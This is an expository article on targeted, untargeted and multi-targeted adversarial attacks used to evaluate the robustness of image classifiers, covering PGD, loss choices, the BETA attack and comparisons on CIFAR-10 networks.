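# Targeted, untargeted and multi-targeted adversarial attacks in robustness evaluation

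## The three ways to state an attack

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers attack their own classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to find out how far accuracy falls under the worst permitted change rather than a random one. The search comes in three forms. An untargeted attack pushes the input away from its correct class and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack pushes it toward one wrong class chosen in advance. A multi-targeted attack runs targeted attacks on several wrong classes and succeeds if any of them causes an error. These forms can give different robustness scores for the same network, and they require different amounts of computation.

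### Classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

Suppose a network is classifying a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small color images in ten classes. Its input is 3,072 numbers, three color values for each of the photograph's 32 by 32 pixels. The network turns these numbers into ten raw scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

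The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make to the input, under a stated measure of size. Two common measures for images are the largest change to any single color value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and Euclidean distance (the $\ell_2$ norm). Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, call $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 the standard budget for CIFAR-10. This budget lets each of an image's 3,072 color values move up or down by as much as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If a picture of a cat is changed this little, a person still sees a cat. If the network now predicts anything else, the changed picture is an adversarial example.

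Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. If a network gets 850 of 1,000 test images right and an attack finds adversarial examples for 350 of those, robust accuracy is 50%. For each of the remaining 500, either no perturbation within the budget causes an error, or the attack failed to find one that does. The result doesn't show which, so 50% is only an upper bound on the true value. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the exact figure is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, judged that approach much harder to carry out. If two attacks respect the same budget and give upper bounds of 50% and 47%, the 47% is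 closer to the true value.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It assumes that the attacker has the network's parameters. On the cat picture it runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture, staying within ε. This is the starting point.
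2. Run the picture forward through the network and compute a loss, a number meant to rise as the network comes closer to an error.
3. Run the computation backward to get the gradient, which gives the effect of each color value on the loss.
4. Move every color value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull any value that has left the allowed region back to its edge. This is the projection.
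6. Check the prediction. If it is wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a set number of steps.

In symbols, with $y$ for the true class, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)$$

(The method performs gradient ascent, despite the "descent" in its name.) A restart is a new run from a random starting point. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an attack with 100 steps and 10 restarts requires up to 2,000 passes per image.

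In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggested that restarts would add little. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks, though isolated ones might exist. That confidence has not held up. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes cases where PGD badly overestimates robustness and traces the failures to the fixed step size and the loss.

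### Three losses

An attack needs a loss because the thing it is after, a wrong prediction, is a yes-or-no event. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips it, so it has no useful gradient. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, set out the usual substitutes. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for a chosen wrong class:

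$$\text{cross-entropy loss} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{margin loss} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\text{logit difference for } t = z_t - z_y$$

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The margin loss is the largest difference, over all wrong classes, between the wrong class's logit and the true class's logit. When the margin loss is positive, the network misclassifies the input.

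Suppose the cat picture has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog, and ignore the other seven classes. The softmax gives cat a probability of 0.71, dog 0.26 and frog 0.04. The cross-entropy loss is 0.35, the margin loss is −1 (dog's logit minus cat's), and the logit difference for frog is −3.

The three losses send the search in different directions from here. The cross-entropy gradient lowers the cat logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its current probability, so dog gets about seven times the weight of frog. The margin loss does not depend on the frog logit while the dog logit is higher. PGD recomputes the margin loss at every step, so the search switches to frog if frog overtakes dog. The logit difference for frog targets frog at every step, regardless of the dog logit.

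Gowal and colleagues found that the cross-entropy and margin losses perform about equally well on most networks. But cross-entropy can fail badly when a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1. Its gradient then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network by dividing all its logits by a constant. This changed none of the network's predictions, but it made PGD, which had been ineffective, much more effective. They proposed dividing the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. They also give a targeted version of this loss.

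### The attacker's goal and the search's loss

The word "targeted" covers two separate choices, the goal (which outcomes count as success) and the loss that the search optimizes. A spammer or malware author has a targeted goal. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe that a malware detector's defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malware. Someone measuring the robust accuracy of an image classifier usually has an untargeted goal, because any misclassification counts against the network, but the search can still use a targeted loss.

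| Attack | What counts as success | What the search raises |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Any wrong prediction | One loss defined by the true class, such as cross-entropy or margin |
| Targeted | The chosen wrong class | The score of that class |
| Multi-targeted | Any wrong prediction in any run | The score of a different wrong class in each run |

A multi-targeted attack combines an untargeted goal with targeted searches. Gowal and colleagues introduced it under the name MultiTargeted and describe it as an untargeted attack with a different loss. Their algorithm is ordinary PGD, but each restart targets a new wrong class, using the difference between that class's logit and the true class's logit as the loss. With ten classes, there are nine targets. If a run on a cat picture targets frog but ends at dog, it still counts as a success because the model has misclassified the picture.

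For the same reason, the logit difference can compare the target with the true class alone. An attacker who needs the answer "frog" must raise the frog logit above those of all nine other classes, and the loss Carlini and Wagner chose for that purpose compares the target with whichever other class has the highest logit.

A network with 1,000 classes has 999 possible targets per image, and attacking all of them takes a lot of compute. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the attack to use only the top-k targets, which are the k wrong classes that rank highest by a chosen score, usually their logits on the unperturbed input.

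AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, mixes the approaches. It contains an untargeted PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss, a targeted PGD variant, a targeted version of the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The two targeted attacks each run on nine target classes. AutoAttack remains a standard test. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness on 1,024 validation images.

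Similar names refer to other attacks. The "multi-target attack" of Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, is a single generator network, trained once, that produces a perturbation toward any requested class. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looks for one perturbation that changes the predictions for many different images to many chosen classes at once. The "top-k" in "top-k attack" usually refers to the network's k highest predictions. The attack in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) must remove the true class from those predictions, and *TkML-AP* (2021) does the same for images with several true labels. Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, fill the k places with chosen wrong labels in a chosen order.

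### Best, average and worst case over targets

Some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others, so a tester who runs targeted attacks has to decide what to report. Carlini and Wagner distinguished three cases. In the best case, the tester attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest. In the average case, the tester attacks one random wrong class. In the worst case, the tester attacks every wrong class and reports the most difficult. The cases are named from the attacker's point of view, so the best case shows the network at its weakest.

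Their attack searches for the smallest change that produces the target class, rather than working within a fixed budget, and they report the size of that change. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the mean Euclidean distance was 0.17 in the best case, 0.33 in the average case and 0.51 in the worst, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the distances were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The attack succeeded on every image in every setting, so the threefold spread on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from the choice of target.

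The spread matters once a budget is fixed. If an image's best-case, average-case and worst-case distances are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51, then under a budget of 0.25 it counts as an error in the best case and as robust in the other two. Robust accuracy is supposed to measure whether any permitted change causes an error. Only the best case measures this, and a multi-targeted attack estimates it. Some published defenses relied on a score against one random target class, which is an easier test for the network.

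### Why the harder goal can find more errors

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, because any perturbation that turns the cat into a frog also turns it into something other than a cat, while the reverse does not hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agree, but add that in practice, targeting the wrong classes sometimes gives better results than one untargeted attack. These statements are consistent because the first compares two goals, while the second compares two ways of searching for the same goal. A tester who targets each of the nine wrong classes and accepts any success has exactly the untargeted goal.

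A short piece of algebra shows that the two searches have the same best possible result. Write $\delta$ for a perturbation within the budget:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \max_{j \neq y}\ \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big] \;=\; \max_{j \neq y}\ \max_{\delta}\ \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

The left side is the highest margin loss that any allowed perturbation can achieve. The right side finds the best logit difference for each wrong class separately and keeps the largest. Both sides give the largest entry in a table with a row for each wrong class and a column for each allowed perturbation, and that entry is the same whether one searches by column or by row.

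Robey and colleagues prove that, for any network, if this number is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. A wrong class is reachable if some allowed perturbation raises its logit above the true class's, so the number is positive exactly when at least one wrong class is reachable. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates, the right side also splits into separate problems, one per wrong class, which is the multi-targeted attack. However, the result applies to the true maxima and doesn't guarantee anything about what a few hundred gradient steps will find.

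It also does not extend to the cross-entropy loss. Even a perfect optimizer of that loss can miss an error, because the loss depends only on the true class's probability, which does not by itself determine the predicted class. In an example adapted from Robey and colleagues to ten classes, one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11 and no other class above 0.10. A second leaves the true class with 0.49 and gives another class 0.51. Only the second causes an error, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attack that maximizes the loss picks the first.

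Their appendix gives an example of a classifier with two inputs, three classes and linear logits. The true class starts with a logit of 1 and both wrong classes with 0, and the attack can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8. To maximize cross-entropy, the attack uses the full distance to lower the true logit to 0.2, which leaves both wrong logits at 0 and the prediction correct. Moving diagonally lowers the true logit only to 0.43 but raises one wrong logit to 0.57, which causes an error. A targeted attack toward either wrong class finds such a point. The example is artificial, and the two untargeted losses perform similarly on most real networks, which suggests that the problem rarely matters much.

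Carlini and Wagner noted in a 2016 footnote that an untargeted attack is a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised testers to state which type of attack they used and said that trying both can help. Many untargeted attacks reduce confidence in the correct class, while targeted ones increase confidence in another, and these are not exact inverses. They placed this advice in the lowest tier of their checklist, among pitfalls they said affect a smaller fraction of evaluations, and gave no measurements for it. They also recommended scoring per example, so that an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it. A multi-targeted attack applies the same rule across target classes.

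If an untargeted attack on the margin loss gives 50% robust accuracy and a multi-targeted attack on the same network and images gives 47%, the algebra implies that both attacks could have found the extra errors. The untargeted search missed them because it stopped at a lower local maximum of the loss.

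## Theory: how an untargeted search ends at the wrong class

A classifier with one input value and three classes is enough to show how a search gets stuck like this. The attack may change the input by any amount $d$ from −1 to 1. Class 0 is the true class, and the two wrong classes have these logit differences:

$$\text{class 1: } -0.6 + 0.5d \qquad\qquad \text{class 2: } -4 - 4.2d$$

Without a perturbation, both logit differences are negative and the prediction is correct. The logit difference for class 1 is closer to zero, but it rises slowly as $d$ increases and reaches only −0.1 at $d = 1$, so no allowed perturbation causes an error toward class 1. The logit difference for class 2 is much lower, but it rises steeply as $d$ decreases and reaches +0.2 at $d = -1$. Every error is therefore toward class 2 and lies between $d = -1$ and $d = -0.95$.

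The margin loss is the higher of the two values at each $d$:

| $d$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 (error) |
| −0.723 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −8.2 | −0.1 (still correct) |

The margin loss is lowest near $d = -0.72$, where the two lines cross, and rises on both sides. To the right of that point, class 1 has the higher logit difference, so the gradient points right and PGD ends at $d = 1$, where the prediction is still correct. PGD reaches the error only if it starts to the left of the crossing, which happens 14% of the time when the starting point is uniformly random. Two restarts raise the chance of success to 26%, and a tester would need 21 runs to pass 95%. Taking more or larger steps per run doesn't help, because the gradient points away from the error everywhere to the right of the crossing.

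A targeted run toward class 2 follows class 2's logit difference alone, which rises to the left everywhere, so it reaches the error from any start. The run toward class 1 fails. Two targeted runs, one per wrong class, therefore always find the error, at the same cost as the two restarts that find it 26% of the time. (Class 2 has the lowest logit on the unperturbed input, but it is the nearer class once each gap is divided by its slope, which matters to a tester who can't afford every target.)

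### Random linear classifiers

These numbers were picked to make the problem severe. Gowal and colleagues drew two similar pictures, one in which PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time and one in which it succeeds 25% of the time. To measure how often the problem arises when the numbers are random, they then generated a million linear classifiers with one input value. They sampled every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and took the class with the highest logit at zero as the true class. The attack could move the input by up to 1 in either direction. They scored the attacks on the inputs for which some allowed perturbation causes an error.

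With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error for 96.16% of the attackable inputs, while the multi-targeted attack, also with two runs, found one for 100%. All of PGD's failures came from inputs with exactly one reachable class, where its success rate was 92.39%. These two PGD success rates imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable class.

PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable. Each logit difference is negative at zero and changes at a constant rate, so a reachable class's logit difference becomes positive toward only one end of the interval. If the two differences become positive at opposite ends, both ends are errors, and PGD succeeds whichever end it reaches. If they become positive at the same end, both slopes point there, and so does the gradient. PGD can therefore fail only when an unreachable class moves the search away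 from the reachable one.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the simulation with more classes, giving PGD one restart fewer than the number of classes. PGD again succeeded less often when fewer classes were reachable. They note that good classifiers have few reachable classes. If the pattern holds for real networks, an untargeted search would overestimate robustness most for the more robust networks. The overestimate may be limited, since two restarts in the simulation missed fewer than 8% of the errors even in the harder half of the cases.

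### The theorems and their proof

The simulation used one input value, but the argument works for any number. Gowal and colleagues prove that if a classifier with $C$ classes is linear and the allowed region is convex, a multi-targeted attack with $C-1$ runs always finds the best possible perturbation. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The proof has four steps:

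1. In a linear classifier, each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values. Subtracting one logit from another gives a function of the same form, so every logit difference is linear.
2. A linear function on a convex region has no poor local maximum. From any point below the top, the straight line to the highest point stays inside the region and rises all the way. One run per wrong class, from any start, therefore reaches that class's maximum.
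3. The highest margin loss in the region equals the largest of these $C-1$ maxima, by the exchange of maxima in the previous section. The best of the $C-1$ runs attains it.
4. The margin loss itself is a maximum of several linear functions. Such a function is convex, which means that it curves upward like a valley or a bowl. Its peaks lie on the edge of the region and can have different heights, so the starting point decides which one PGD climbs. Cross-entropy is also convex for a linear classifier, so it has the same weakness.

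For the $\ell_\infty$ budget, each class's maximum has a simple formula. If a wrong class has logit difference $b$ on the unperturbed input and its gradient there is $a$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; (b + a \cdot \delta) \;=\; b + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

The attack gets there by moving every input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. In the example this gives −4 + 4.2 = 0.2 for class 2 and −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 for class 1. (If some pixels reach the end of the valid color range first, they stop there, and the argument still works.)

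The result is optimal for the margin but not always for the cross-entropy loss, although the theorem claims both. A tester needs the highest margin, because it is positive whenever an error exists. In the two-input linear example that Robey and colleagues constructed, the cross-entropy is highest at a point where neither targeted run ends. Missing that point does not matter to a tester, because the network classifies it correctly.

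A second theorem requires the classifier to be linear only inside the allowed region around one input, and the same $C-1$ runs then suffice for that input. The usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets always give convex regions, so for standard image tests the question is how close to linear the network is within the budget.

### When the network is not linear

Gowal and colleagues argue that if the allowed perturbations produce a convex set of logit vectors, the guarantee for linear classifiers carries over to a deep network. This seems to overestimate PGD, which moves through pixel space rather than logit space. For example, with two classes, the true class's logit could stay fixed at zero while the other logit rises to a low peak on one side and a high peak on the other as the input changes. The possible logit vectors then form a line segment, which is convex, but a PGD run can still stop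 at the low peak. The locally linear theorem avoids this problem because a linear function can't have two peaks.

They also show that the convexity of the allowed region matters even for a linear classifier. Their counterexamples have two input values, three classes and a non-convex allowed region. In one, PGD on the margin loss reaches the worst-case perturbation from more starting points than the multi-targeted attack does. After a slight shift of the input, the multi-targeted attack succeeds from more starting points. In a non-convex region, a search can stop short of the maximum even when the loss is linear. For example, in an L-shaped region, a search that heads up and to the right ends at the tip of whichever arm it started in, and the loss can be lower at one tip than at the other.

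A targeted search can also fail in a convex region if the network is nonlinear enough. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, give an example with one input value and two classes. The input starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 either way. The network makes errors only toward −2, but the gradient of the logit difference at 0 points toward +2, and the search ends there with the prediction still correct. With only one wrong class, the margin loss and the targeted loss are the same function, so choosing a target can't help.

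In that example, the two parts of the logit difference favor opposite directions. Moving left raises the wrong logit and leads to an error, while moving right lowers the true logit. The true logit changes faster at the starting point, so the search moves right, away from the error. Ma and colleagues found signs of the same effect in trained CIFAR-10 networks. When they ran 20 steps of PGD on four networks with very uneven gradients, raising only the highest wrong logit fooled more images than raising the full margin. The full margin worked better on a network with standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Their attack starts some runs by raising the highest wrong logit and others by lowering the true one, and it finishes every run by raising the full margin.

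If targeted runs can fail, splitting runs among classes may work less well than repeating an untargeted attack. Suppose a tester has nine runs on a ten-class network and only one wrong class is reachable. An untargeted attack can find that class on any of the nine runs, while a multi-targeted attack aims at it only once. If each untargeted run succeeds 14% of the time, as in the opening example, at least one of the nine succeeds 74% of the time. The single targeted run must therefore succeed more than 74% of the time for the multi-targeted attack to do better (ignoring errors that the other eight runs might find by accident). It always succeeds on a linear classifier, but it might not on a strongly curved one, and then extra restarts could be more useful than extra targets.

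So it matters how linear trained networks are. To measure this, Gowal and colleagues picked a hundred random points within the perturbation budget around each of ten test images and computed the gradient of each logit at every point. If a network is exactly linear, a logit has the same gradient at all hundred points. A matrix of these gradients has only one nonzero singular value, because they all lie along one direction. In a less linear network, the gradients spread over more directions.

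By this measure, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear around the test images. Their MNIST networks were less linear, except for one small network. Earlier work had also found that adversarial training makes networks more linear near the training examples. The theory therefore predicts that multi-targeted attacks have a clear advantage on robust CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller advantage, or none, on MNIST. Their attacks on trained networks broadly followed this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because a network can be nearly linear by this measure and still have a few images where a targeted run stops early.

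### Two further faults of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy depends on the starting point, as the margin loss does, but it has two further faults. They are easiest to see when the loss is written in terms of logit differences. Let $m_j = z_j - z_y$ be the logit difference for wrong class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. Then

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{m_j}\Big), \qquad \nabla\,\text{cross-entropy} = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, \nabla m_j$$

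The gradient formula rearranges one from Croce and Hein. Each $\nabla m_j$ is the direction that a targeted attack on class $j$ would follow. Cross-entropy adds these directions, weighted by the current probabilities, so if two wrong classes require opposite changes to the input, their contributions partly or completely cancel.

In the opening example, the probability-weighted slopes of the two classes cancel at about $d = -0.27$, where class 1 is 8.4 times as probable as class 2 but class 2's slope is 8.4 times as steep. PGD on cross-entropy finds the error from any start to the left of that point. It succeeds from 36% of starts, or 60% of the time with two restarts, compared with 14% and 26% for the margin loss. The margin loss ignores class 2 until class 2 overtakes class 1, whereas cross-entropy gives class 2's steep slope some weight earlier. So averaging can also help, and neither loss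 is safer in every case.

Cancellation harms the attack more in Robey and colleagues' two-input example. Moving the input sideways raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount. The two wrong classes start with equal probabilities, so their sideways contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, and the remaining gradient only lowers the true class's logit. Extra restarts don't help because cross-entropy has a single peak in the allowed region, and every run that converges ends there with the prediction still correct. The margin loss has two peaks, one for each wrong class, and the model misclassifies the input at both.

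The other fault, which the previous section illustrated with ten classes, is that the perturbation with the higher cross-entropy need not be the one that causes an error. With $K$ classes, the prediction is wrong if the true class's probability is below $1/K$ and right if it is above $1/2$. The prediction is therefore right when the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and wrong when the loss is above $\log K$. Between those values, the prediction can be either right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 1.10 for three classes, to 2.30 for ten and to 6.91 for a thousand. It is empty for two classes, so this fault requires at least three.

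*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within the standard 8/255 budget. In one, the true class had a probability of 30.25% and the next class 20.24%, so the network was right, with a loss of 1.196. In the other, the true class had a higher probability, 34.74%, but a wrong class had 57.45%, so the network was wrong even though the loss was lower, at 1.057. This one image shows that the fault occurs in trained networks, but not how often. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which studies attacks that can only query a network, uses the term "class drift" for the underlying behavior, in which a loss lowers the true class's probability without directing the freed probability to any particular class.

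Liu and colleagues consider margin losses prone to local maxima, so they do not simply switch to one. Their attack first lowers the true class's probability and then, in stages, lowers the probabilities of less probable classes so that the leading wrong class's probability can grow. When both attacks ran for 1,000 steps, theirs produced an error rate that was on average 3.49 percentage points higher than PGD's across five training methods, two datasets and two measures of perturbation size. Part of this gain may come from the staged search rather than the new loss.

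In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) conclude that no single loss is best for every network. Switching between losses within one run beat PGD with any single loss on all 25 networks they tested. They suggest that switching helps the search visit more distant points, which fits the local-maximum explanation. A multi-targeted attack also varies the loss, but from one run to the next.

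### Robey and colleagues' best targeted attack

Robey and colleagues trace the second fault of cross-entropy to its origin as a training loss. A network's error on an input is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never below this error. This makes it useful for training, because if the loss falls far enough, the error must be 0.

The loss is only an upper bound on the error, so an attacker who increases the loss does not necessarily increase the error. In their example from the previous section, the loss grows without limit as the number of classes grows, while the error remains 0. They conclude that the defender should still minimize a loss such as cross-entropy, but the attacker should maximize the logit difference for each wrong class separately and keep the best result.

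Their proof supports the first part of this advice, using the logit difference instead of cross-entropy, for any network, provided the attack finds the true maximum. It doesn't support the second part, searching the classes separately, because the margin loss has the same maximum that the separate searches would find. They recommend separate searches because taking a maximum over classes puts kinks in the loss, while each logit difference is smooth almost everywhere. Gowal and colleagues' argument seems stronger on this point. In the opening example, PGD fails because the kink is at the bottom of a valley, and the kink does no harm by itself.

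Robey and colleagues describe their result as an extension of Gowal and colleagues' theorem from linear classifiers to arbitrary ones, but the two results guarantee different things. Gowal and colleagues prove that the search reaches the maximum, which requires linearity. Robey and colleagues prove, without assuming linearity, that finding the maximum is enough to determine whether an error exists, but they don't prove that the search finds it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* leaves an analysis of the attack's convergence to future work.

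They call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". For one image it runs as follows:

1. For each wrong class, draw a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. For each class, compute the gradient of its logit difference at its own perturbation and take a step upward. An off-the-shelf optimizer such as Adam or RMSprop sets the size of the step.
3. Project each perturbation back into the allowed region and the valid range of colors.
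4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Compare the final logit differences and return the perturbation with the largest one.

BETA differs from the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues only in its optimizer settings and some bookkeeping. Their attack runs the targets one after another and checks for an error at every step, whereas BETA updates all the targets in parallel and compares them at the end.

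Robey and colleagues tested BETA, with 30 steps and one start per class, on nine of the top CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, so at worst BETA missed about 17 more errors per 10,000 images. On the strongest network, robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was also 5.11 times faster on average.

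A much simpler attack can therefore achieve most of AutoAttack's strength on these networks. But the results don't show that BETA's plain logit difference is better than other targeted losses. AutoAttack's targeted PGD variant, also limited to 30 steps and one start, gave the same robust accuracy as BETA on one network and slightly lower accuracy on the other eight.

They also used BETA for adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. If the cause is a loss that produces weak adversarial examples, then training on BETA's examples should prevent it. They trained several small networks, saved each one at its best point and at the end of training, and attacked both versions. These are some of the robust accuracies, in percent (TRADES and MART are two published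 variants of adversarial training):

| Training method | 40-step PGD, best version | 40-step PGD, final version | 10-step BETA, best version | 10-step BETA, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91 | 39.45 | 43.64 | 40.21 |
| TRADES | 47.76 | 42.92 | 44.31 | 40.97 |
| MART | 48.41 | 41.55 | 44.81 | 41.22 |
| BETA | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.54 | 44.36 |

The BETA-trained network lost almost no robustness between its best and final versions, while the others lost several points. Its best version was about as robust as theirs, so BETA improved stability rather than peak robustness. Training takes longer because BETA computes a perturbation for every class and keeps only one. A smoothed version proposed in the appendix uses all the perturbations and gives more weight to those with larger logit differences.

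The same experiments allow a rough comparison of BETA and ordinary PGD as tests. Across all seven training setups, BETA gave the lower robust accuracy for 12 of the 14 saved networks. For the best versions, the gap ranged from 0.7 to 3.6 points. One exception was the final version of the PGD-trained network, where robust accuracy was 40.21% under BETA and 39.45% under PGD, so BETA missed errors that PGD had found. BETA also used more computation, taking ten steps toward each of nine wrong classes, or 90 gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for PGD.

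## Controlled comparisons on the same networks

BETA took more than twice as many gradient steps as PGD in those tests, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. A cleaner test gives the attacks being compared the same number of steps on the same network, as Gowal and colleagues did in 2019. Studies in 2020 and 2022 compared attacks on more networks but matched their budgets less carefully. All of these studies attacked convolutional image classifiers published between about 2017 and 2021, so their scores do not reflect current standings. In 2023, the strongest CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues attacked had a higher robust accuracy than any CIFAR-10 network reported below.

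### Equal numbers of gradient steps

In Gowal and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, the multi-targeted attack made 20 runs of 200 steps toward each target class. PGD made the same total number of runs, all using the same untargeted loss. With all nine wrong classes as targets, each attack had 180 runs and up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

The tuning favored PGD. On each network, PGD used the strongest combination of optimizer, step size and untargeted loss from a grid search. The multi-targeted attack used the same settings on every network. It ran Adam with a step size of 0.1, which dropped to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 at three quarters. The grid for PGD included this schedule, so better tuning can't explain a win for the multi-targeted attack.

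They attacked four networks at the standard budget of 8/255: one from Mądry and colleagues, one trained with TRADES, a 106-layer network trained with extra unlabeled images, and an adversarially trained network of their own. The multi-targeted attack gave the lowest robust accuracy on all four. Targeting just two classes per image clearly beat PGD on every network except Mądry and colleagues'. Adding restarts barely improved PGD, and a single run per target class found more errors than hundreds of PGD restarts. This fits the one-input example in the previous section, where most starting points lead away from the only reachable class.

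They also ran much longer attacks on networks with public leaderboards, where researchers competed to find the strongest attack. Each attack in this table had up to 180,000 gradient steps per image:

| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | PGD | Multi-targeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

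The last column counts an image as broken if any attack broke it. These attacks include a hybrid that adds runs on the margin loss to the targeted runs and uses about 11% more computation. The 44.03% in the paper's abstract is the hybrid's score. Of the 10,000 test images, the multi-targeted attack broke at least 46 that PGD had missed on the first network and at least 63 on the TRADES network. On each network, the other attacks together broke only two images that the multi-targeted attack had missed.

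The half-point gap is small, but PGD was unlikely to close it with more steps. With 200 steps per image, tuned PGD had already reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 45.18%. Taking 900 times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, and switching to targeted runs with the same amount of computation lowered it by another 0.46. On the TRADES network, increasing PGD from 1,000 steps to 180,000 lowered accuracy by 0.35 points, and targeting lowered it by another 0.63.

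### Could extra restarts close a larger gap?

The gap was much larger on the 106-layer network. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) had trained it in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* to test whether unlabeled images could improve robustness. The network's robust accuracy was 63.65% under a 20-step attack on the cross-entropy loss, 61.10% under tuned untargeted PGD on the margin loss, and 56.30% under the multi-targeted attack. The last two scores differ by 4.80 points, so the multi-targeted attack broke about 8% of the images that had survived untargeted PGD.

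The two attacks had unequal budgets. Untargeted PGD had 20 restarts of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps per image, while the multi-targeted attack had 20 such restarts for each of nine classes, or 36,000 steps. But Uesato and colleagues had also tried untargeted PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and it did slightly worse than with 20 restarts of 200 steps. The larger run used 100,000 steps per image, 25 times as many as the smaller one and nearly three times as many as the multi-targeted attack.

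The shorter runs leave some doubt, since 100 steps may be too few for some images, but Gowal and colleagues' equal-budget test removes most of it. They attacked a 106-layer network from the same project, kept PGD's runs at 200 steps, and saw almost no improvement when they raised the number of runs to 180. More restarts on the same loss would probably not have closed the gap.

Uesato and colleagues took four images on which the multi-targeted attack had succeeded and PGD had failed, and plotted the margin loss for each over a two-dimensional slice of the allowed region. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but across a large part of the slice the gradient led PGD toward the wrong side. The plots show that the mechanism from the linear examples also occurs in a trained network, though four images are too few to tell how common it is.

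Two of their other checks had looked reassuring. On randomly chosen images, PGD's final losses clustered tightly across restarts, which they took as a sign that PGD was close to the best perturbation. The same observation had made Mądry and colleagues confident in PGD in 2017. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and measured a robust accuracy of 64.9%, no lower than PGD's. Neither check could rule out errors that both attacks miss. Restarts can agree because they all reach the same wrong peak in the loss, and SPSA is likely to reach it too if it follows the same loss.

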